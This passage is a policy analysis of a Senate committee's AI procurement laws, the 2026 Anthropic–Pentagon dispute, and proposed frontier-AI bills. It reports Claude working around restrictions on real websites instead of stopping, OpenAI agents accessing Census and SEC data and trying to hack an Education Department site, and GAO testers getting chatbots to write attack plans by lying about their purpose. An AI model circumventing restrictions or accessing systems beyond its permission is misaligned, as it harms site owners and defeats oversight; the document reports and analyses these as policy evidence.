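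Congress has also considered rules about where AI comes from, such as the ban on AI from foreign adversaries in Scott's No Adversarial AI Act. M-25-22 already favors American products, and GSA's March draft included a definition of "American AI Systems." A ban would push vendors to replace Chinese models in what they sell to agencies, but an American model could comply without any safety testing.

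Jacky Rosen, a Democrat on the committee and a former programmer, argued at the 2023 hearing for a software bill of materials, which is a list of a program's components. A Senate defense bill has since proposed a version for AI. Such a list would help an agency find a compromised component or a banned model, but it would not describe how the finished system behaves.

### Have companies changed anything?

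None of the four organizations that endorsed PREPARED in the committee's first announcement, *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, develops frontier models. IBM, which sells AI to agencies, endorsed the bill later. An endorsement shows that a company could accept a rule, but the company may already do what the rule requires.

Documented changes in safety practice are much harder to find. Roberts said the Joint AI Center asked bidders for a plan showing how they would follow the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI. The center could weigh these plans when choosing a winner. But he said his team had avoided being too restrictive because it wanted to attract companies. He did not describe any vendor changing what it sold to other customers.

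The changes that companies have clearly made for the government are separate products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. Anthropic followed in June with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that it says refuse less often when handling classified material. These products count against the theory, which depends on a second version being too expensive. A developer can train the underlying model once and then adjust its behavior, hosting and terms for a particular customer for far less than the cost of training. A rule about how developers test a model during training would be harder to confine to government customers, but the table contains no such rule.

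Developers may have changed internal practices to satisfy federal buyers without saying so. Contracts are often confidential, and a company might prefer to describe a safety measure as its own idea. But in the one public negotiation over contract terms that has before-and-after texts, the one over the GSA clause, the government was the side that changed its position.

### The FedRAMP comparison

Supporters of buying rules often point to FedRAMP, the GSA program that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Democrat Maggie Hassan, who had worked with Peters to write the program into law in 2022, asked at the hearing whether a similar program could evaluate the safety of AI products. Roberts thought it would help, though he said FedRAMP's security requirements had been a challenge for his own projects.

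FedRAMP has most of what the AI rules lack. A vendor documents how it meets a fixed list of security controls, an independent assessor usually tests the service, and the vendor keeps reporting after approval. Agencies are not supposed to use a service without approval, which gives vendors a strong reason to comply.

FedRAMP shaped the market for government cloud services. States liked the model enough that a nonprofit launched an equivalent for them, StateRAMP, in 2021. It is less clear that FedRAMP raised security for everyone. Amazon and Microsoft both built separate government clouds, so the strictest requirements did not automatically reach their ordinary customers, although some of the engineering probably did. Enforcement was also uneven. In *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), GAO reported that 15 of 24 major agencies did not always use FedRAMP to authorize their cloud services.

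Another problem for an AI version of FedRAMP is that there is no settled list of controls to check. Security engineers had spent decades agreeing on how to encrypt data and restrict access before FedRAMP began in 2011. Ghani suggested that agencies could standardize most of the questions they ask AI vendors, such as how the vendor built a system and whom the system fails, but that the right answers would depend on the use. Standard questions would make buyers better informed, but probably wouldn't produce a single safety standard that developers would apply everywhere.

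### How much the government's money matters

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The figure was a ceiling over two years. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, the full $200 million equals about 26 hours of revenue, or roughly 0.15 percent of sales over the contract's two years.

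The contract mattered more when Anthropic signed it, because private demand has since grown and the government's share of revenue has shrunk. The company put its annualized revenue at just over $5 billion in August 2025, so $100 million a year would have been about 2 percent. A customer of that size is useful but could hardly dictate how a company trains its models.

Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for AI models. In August 2025 GSA announced deals that gave agencies ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency for a year, and Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents. If all 24 of the largest agencies had taken the Claude offer, Anthropic would have received $24. Canceling a contract like that would save the vendor money, so the threat of cancellation gives an agency little financial leverage.

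But companies presumably sell at these prices because they expect federal employees to get used to their products and agencies to pay more later. Approval to work on classified networks takes time and keeps competitors out, and a company trusted by the military may find it easier to sell to banks and hospitals. Raj told the committee that investors were putting large sums into AI companies in the hope of winning meaningful government contracts. Officials also decide who hears about threats early and who gets consulted on policy. Contract revenue doesn't capture any of this, so the calculation above understates the government's leverage by an amount that is hard to estimate.

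### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department tested that leverage. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Press Rundown reported, and the negotiations failed.

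The department could have let the contract end, but the administration went much further. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 27 and March 3 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

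Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal authorities, and the courts disagreed. In late August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It called the government's record "slim" and found the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

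That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse expects the court to agree, based on three earlier cases in which it reversed rulings for the executive branch.

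The committee did not cause any of this. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the designation still in force rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It does not rest on any of the committee's three AI laws.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He writes that a company can criticize the government and turn down its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty if a vendor it relies on keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good argument for choosing another vendor but a weaker one for punishing the first, and Anthropic says neither of its lawsuits seeks to force the government to buy from it.

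The case offers mixed evidence that the government can influence AI companies through procurement. The government's main leverage turned out to be exclusion, since a ban that applies to contractors can affect far more business than a $200 million contract. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, yet it kept its two restrictions. If a threat that large didn't change its policy, a clause in an ordinary contract probably wouldn't have either, though a smaller company with fewer private customers might have given in.

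The federal government can use its bargaining power to ask AI developers for more safeguards, as Peters assumed it would, but an administration that considers a developer's safeguards an obstacle can use it to ask for fewer. The September ruling, if it stands, lets the Pentagon treat a vendor's insistence on safeguards as a security risk. Congress could narrow that discretion by specifying which vendor restrictions an agency may not penalize, but the committee's procurement laws don't address the question.

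## What rules on federal use leave out: frontier AI risks and the committee's response in 2026

Every safeguard in the committee's AI laws applies only when an agency uses an AI system or wants to. A developer can train a model, test it and use it for the company's own research for months before any agency has a use to list in an inventory. Critics of use-based rules argue that some of the worst risks arise during those months.

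METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a check just before release comes too late. Before then, a thief could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, added that companies might use their best systems internally to speed up AI research while few outsiders knew how capable those systems had become. Neither work is about the committee, but both object to rules that begin at public release, and rules on federal use usually start to apply even later.

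Civil liberties lawyers make a separate complaint about the exemptions for defense and intelligence. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU argued in *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* (2023) that such exemptions remove safeguards where the government's power over people is greatest. The exemptions also keep some uses of frontier models out of public view. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems, and that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours. It had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The Advancing American AI Act doesn't require the intelligence agencies to list a project like this anywhere.

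### An incident outside the rules

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

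Suppose one of the websites belonged to a civilian agency that complied with every federal AI rule. The agency could still have first learned of the incident from Anthropic. Its inventory would not have listed Claude's activity, because the agency was not the one using Claude. It would not have had to write an impact assessment, since OMB's risk practices apply when an agency relies on a model's output for a serious decision. Any contract it had with Anthropic would have covered the service it was buying, but probably not the company's own experiments.

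Federal information security law, which is also within the committee's jurisdiction, requires agencies to secure their networks and report major breaches. It covers the agency's side of such an incident but not a developer's decision to connect an evaluation to the live internet, where a safeguard would have helped most.

In September, Nextgov/FCW reported similar incidents in which OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

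### What can be said for the committee's approach

Senate rules never gave the committee the job of regulating AI developers, which explains much of why its laws leave them out. But the committee can evidently write duties for private companies when the Department of Homeland Security enforces them. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 grew out of a bill by Peters and Portman, the committee's two leaders at the time. It requires CISA, the department's civilian cybersecurity agency, to make companies in sectors such as energy and finance report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The committee could have tried something similar for AI developers, at least for reporting incidents.

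In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed a House bill on those lines, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that the department considers too dangerous. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. A Senate version would be more likely to go to the committee than a bill that put the regulator in the Commerce Department, though the parliamentarian might still decide that its main subject was commerce.

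A better defense is that ordinary government AI can hurt people now. An agency that wrongly denies a disability claim or misidentifies someone in a photograph does serious harm, even with a system far less capable than a frontier model. *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes the executive branch, argues that a March 2026 GAO report on the ways AI can expose or misuse personal data shows agencies falling short on privacy. A law on how developers train frontier models would do little about these problems, so rules on frontier development and rules on federal use are not substitutes for each other.

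Supporters can also argue that the government needs people who understand AI before it can regulate anyone. Officials at five agencies told GAO that their challenges in buying AI included getting access to experts, writing contract requirements, and testing systems early and continuously. One of the five, the Commerce Department, would have to supervise frontier developers under the main bills of late 2026, and the committee's work on training and hiring would be useful there. But an employee who has learned to write a good AI contract would still need much more expertise to judge whether an unreleased model might evade its monitors.

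### Extreme risks before 2026

The committee had already given extreme risks some attention. Portman and Peters also wrote the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress enacted in December 2022 in the same defense act as the Advancing American AI Act. The risk management act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide. Along with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, it covers accidental or intentional threats from emerging technologies.

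The act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, a year to assess these risks, and requires a new assessment every ten years. They must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to the government's disaster plans, test it in an exercise and recommend improvements to Congress. These steps mostly prepare the government to cope with a catastrophe, and the act places no duties on AI developers.

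RAND, a research organization, carried out the assessment for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues treated AI as one of six threats, the only one that is a technology in general civilian use. They mostly described how it could worsen other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, but also considered that it could destabilize economies and governments or leave humans without control over their future. They stressed that these risks were very uncertain. By law, the next full assessment is not due until the 2030s. That schedule may be reasonable for asteroids, but it is far too slow for AI.

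The committee also heard this criticism directly in March 2023, when Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, testified at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities*. He warned that commercial companies were driving AI, often outside the government's national security frameworks, and that policy was falling behind. That September, a subcommittee chaired by Hassan held another hearing on threats to national security from advanced technology. Yet the committee's main AI bill of 2024, the PREPARED for AI Act, dealt only with what agencies buy and use.

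### The hearing on "rogue" agents

A series of hacks shifted the committee's attention in 2026, and the shift came from Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican subcommittee chair, rather than from Paul. In July OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Hawley then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about his subcommittee's plans to investigate the company's role in a July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

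Hawley chairs the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, an unusual place for the subject. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) lists the five witnesses at its September 30 hearing: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos. Hawley also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

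Hobbhahn's proposals came closest to filling the gap that METR and Apollo had described. Under them, Congress would require evaluations inside companies while they develop models and use them internally. Companies would also have to preserve their agents' "chain of thought," the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Investigators could then reconstruct what an agent did and perhaps why, if the written reasoning is accurate, which is not guaranteed.

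Ohm thought existing law could do more than people assumed. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair and deceptive practices, and victims can sue under state law. He was less confident about criminal law, because hacking statutes may require proof of intent and Congress wrote that standard for human offenders. He wanted strict liability for AI developers, which would make a company pay for the harm its system caused even without proof that the company had been careless.

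In 2024, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* for *Time* with Dean Ball. They called for companies to disclose the capabilities of models still in development, publish the goals they train models to follow, explain why they believe their systems are safe, and protect whistleblowers. These duties would inform the public without giving the government the power to stop a model, but they would apply much earlier than any rule on federal use.

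Republicans on the subcommittee disagreed. Hawley wanted new regulation and compared AI agents to any other product that a company might make recklessly. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried more about losing to China, which was closer to the White House's view. Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting, so some Republicans who would not accept a licensing system may support disclosure rules. Trump had met AI executives the day before and announced that they had signed a safety commitment, which he called "morally binding."

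Democrats argued that a moral commitment was not enough. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the government could not rely on voluntary promises from companies and needed some input to keep those promises from being "empty declarations." Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wanted mandatory testing. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and a company that keeps one may lose ground to a competitor that doesn't. The October disclosures gave the Democrats' argument some support, since the companies themselves were deciding when to test on the live internet and when to tell anyone what had happened.

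### Hawley's bills and the review boards

Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a liability bill around the time of the hearing. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said beforehand that under the plan companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. This is narrower than Ohm's strict liability. A victim who sued over a rogue agent would have to show that the developer had taken an unreasonable risk, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

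Hawley had already proposed a broader liability law with Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025. That bill would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue over harm the systems cause, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. It shares its name, the AI LEAD Act, with the committee's stalled bill on Chief AI Officers. Liability bills like this would normally go to the Judiciary Committee.

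The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, test advanced AI to find dangers before they cause harm. The department would evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents," including loss of control, foreign adversaries' use of a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labor market. In September the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election. Neither this bill nor Hawley's liability bill had become law by early December.

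Other members wanted to investigate incidents after the fact, as the government does with plane crashes. In September, Democrat Ed Markey proposed a federal board to examine AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A separate bipartisan bill in November would create a review board, set safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use, and increase coordination between CISA and technology providers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

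The November proposal suits the committee better than any of Hawley's bills, because federal agents and CISA are both clearly within its jurisdiction. It is also a good test of codification. Biden created an earlier Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, and it lost all its members in January 2025, when Homeland Security dismissed everyone serving on its advisory committees. A statute would have made it harder to dismiss the board's members without replacing them, though it would not have guaranteed good appointments.

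### Bills that would regulate developers

The most ambitious proposals of late 2026 would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place, but they differ on when the government would intervene.

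| Proposal | Department in charge | Main approach | Would it have covered Claude's actions on agency websites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Perhaps, if evaluators had looked before the model was released |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Approval before an advanced model's release | Not through the approval rule, if the model was still in internal testing |
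| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability | Probably, through both |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | Federal testing, including for loss of control | Perhaps, if tests had revealed the behavior |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | None; prosecutors and courts | Criminal and civil liability for hacking | Only if the actions counted as hacking and the developer was at fault |
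| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Shutdown orders and incident reports | Probably, through a required report if the incident was serious enough |

The SAFE AI Act addresses the critics' concerns most directly because it would place evaluators inside companies, much as Hobbhahn proposed, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act gives the government a strong power when a model is released, which is too late to prevent an accident during internal testing.

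Republican Jay Obernolte has championed the FRONTIER Act, by Democrat Lori Trahan. ArcaMax described what appears to be an earlier version, which would have required outside auditors to check developers' safety practices twice a year and report to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers that avoided the audits or misled the auditors could have owed up to $1 million a day. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the overall effort but objected to the audit requirements.

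If Congress chooses the Commerce Department as the regulator, the Senate Commerce Committee will probably write the Senate bill and oversee the regulator. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, has already joined Republican Mike Rounds in pressing the administration for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, as the committee announced in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs would keep a supporting role, checking whether the new regulator could hire enough specialists and whether agencies reported attacks on their own systems.

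### Hassan takes over

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire is in line to chair the committee because Peters is retiring and Paul will lose the chair, according to Starks (2026) in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*. Hassan told Starks that the committee's work includes "guarding against emerging threats like artificial intelligence security risks," alongside terrorism, fentanyl trafficking and cybersecurity. Votewiser's *Margaret Wood Hassan NH Democratic Senator* reproduces a November 4 post that promised the committee would investigate corruption but did not mention AI.

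Two weeks later Hassan made a firmer commitment. One of her first hearings in January will be on AI risks and ways to improve safety (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Hassan had asked GAO to find out whether someone could use commercial AI to plan an attack. In covert tests in the spring of 2026, GAO investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to each produce a plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved bombs meant to cause mass casualties, and two involved attacks on the electrical grid with drones or firearms.

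The plans had flaws, including misplaced roads in one and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see, according to the longer copy of the story at CP24. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that determined testers could get harmful content by lying about their purpose, but it could not verify the findings. The most important question is how much the chatbots added to what the same investigators could have found with an ordinary search engine. A successful plan is alarming either way, but only that difference would show how much new danger AI had created. Still, GAO examined the models that companies sell to the public, which no agency inventory does, and it needed no new law to do so.

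Hassan has also supported regulating developers. In December 2024 she joined Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King in introducing the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to guard against frontier models being used for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The bill expired within weeks. Even Hassan's proposal would have given the main job to an agency that another committee oversees.

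House Democrats may move in the same direction. At a December 2 hearing, they signaled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Experts also expect Democrats to look more closely at CISA, which has lost nearly a third of its staff, and to speed up work on AI security (Geller, 2026, *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress*).

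Sponsors will have to reintroduce any current bills that Congress has not passed by January 3. Most would then need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who in September called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Paul could also remain an obstacle, since he has blocked cybersecurity legislation from the minority before. Michael Garcia, a former government cyber official, joked that cyber bills would flourish if Paul leaves the committee.
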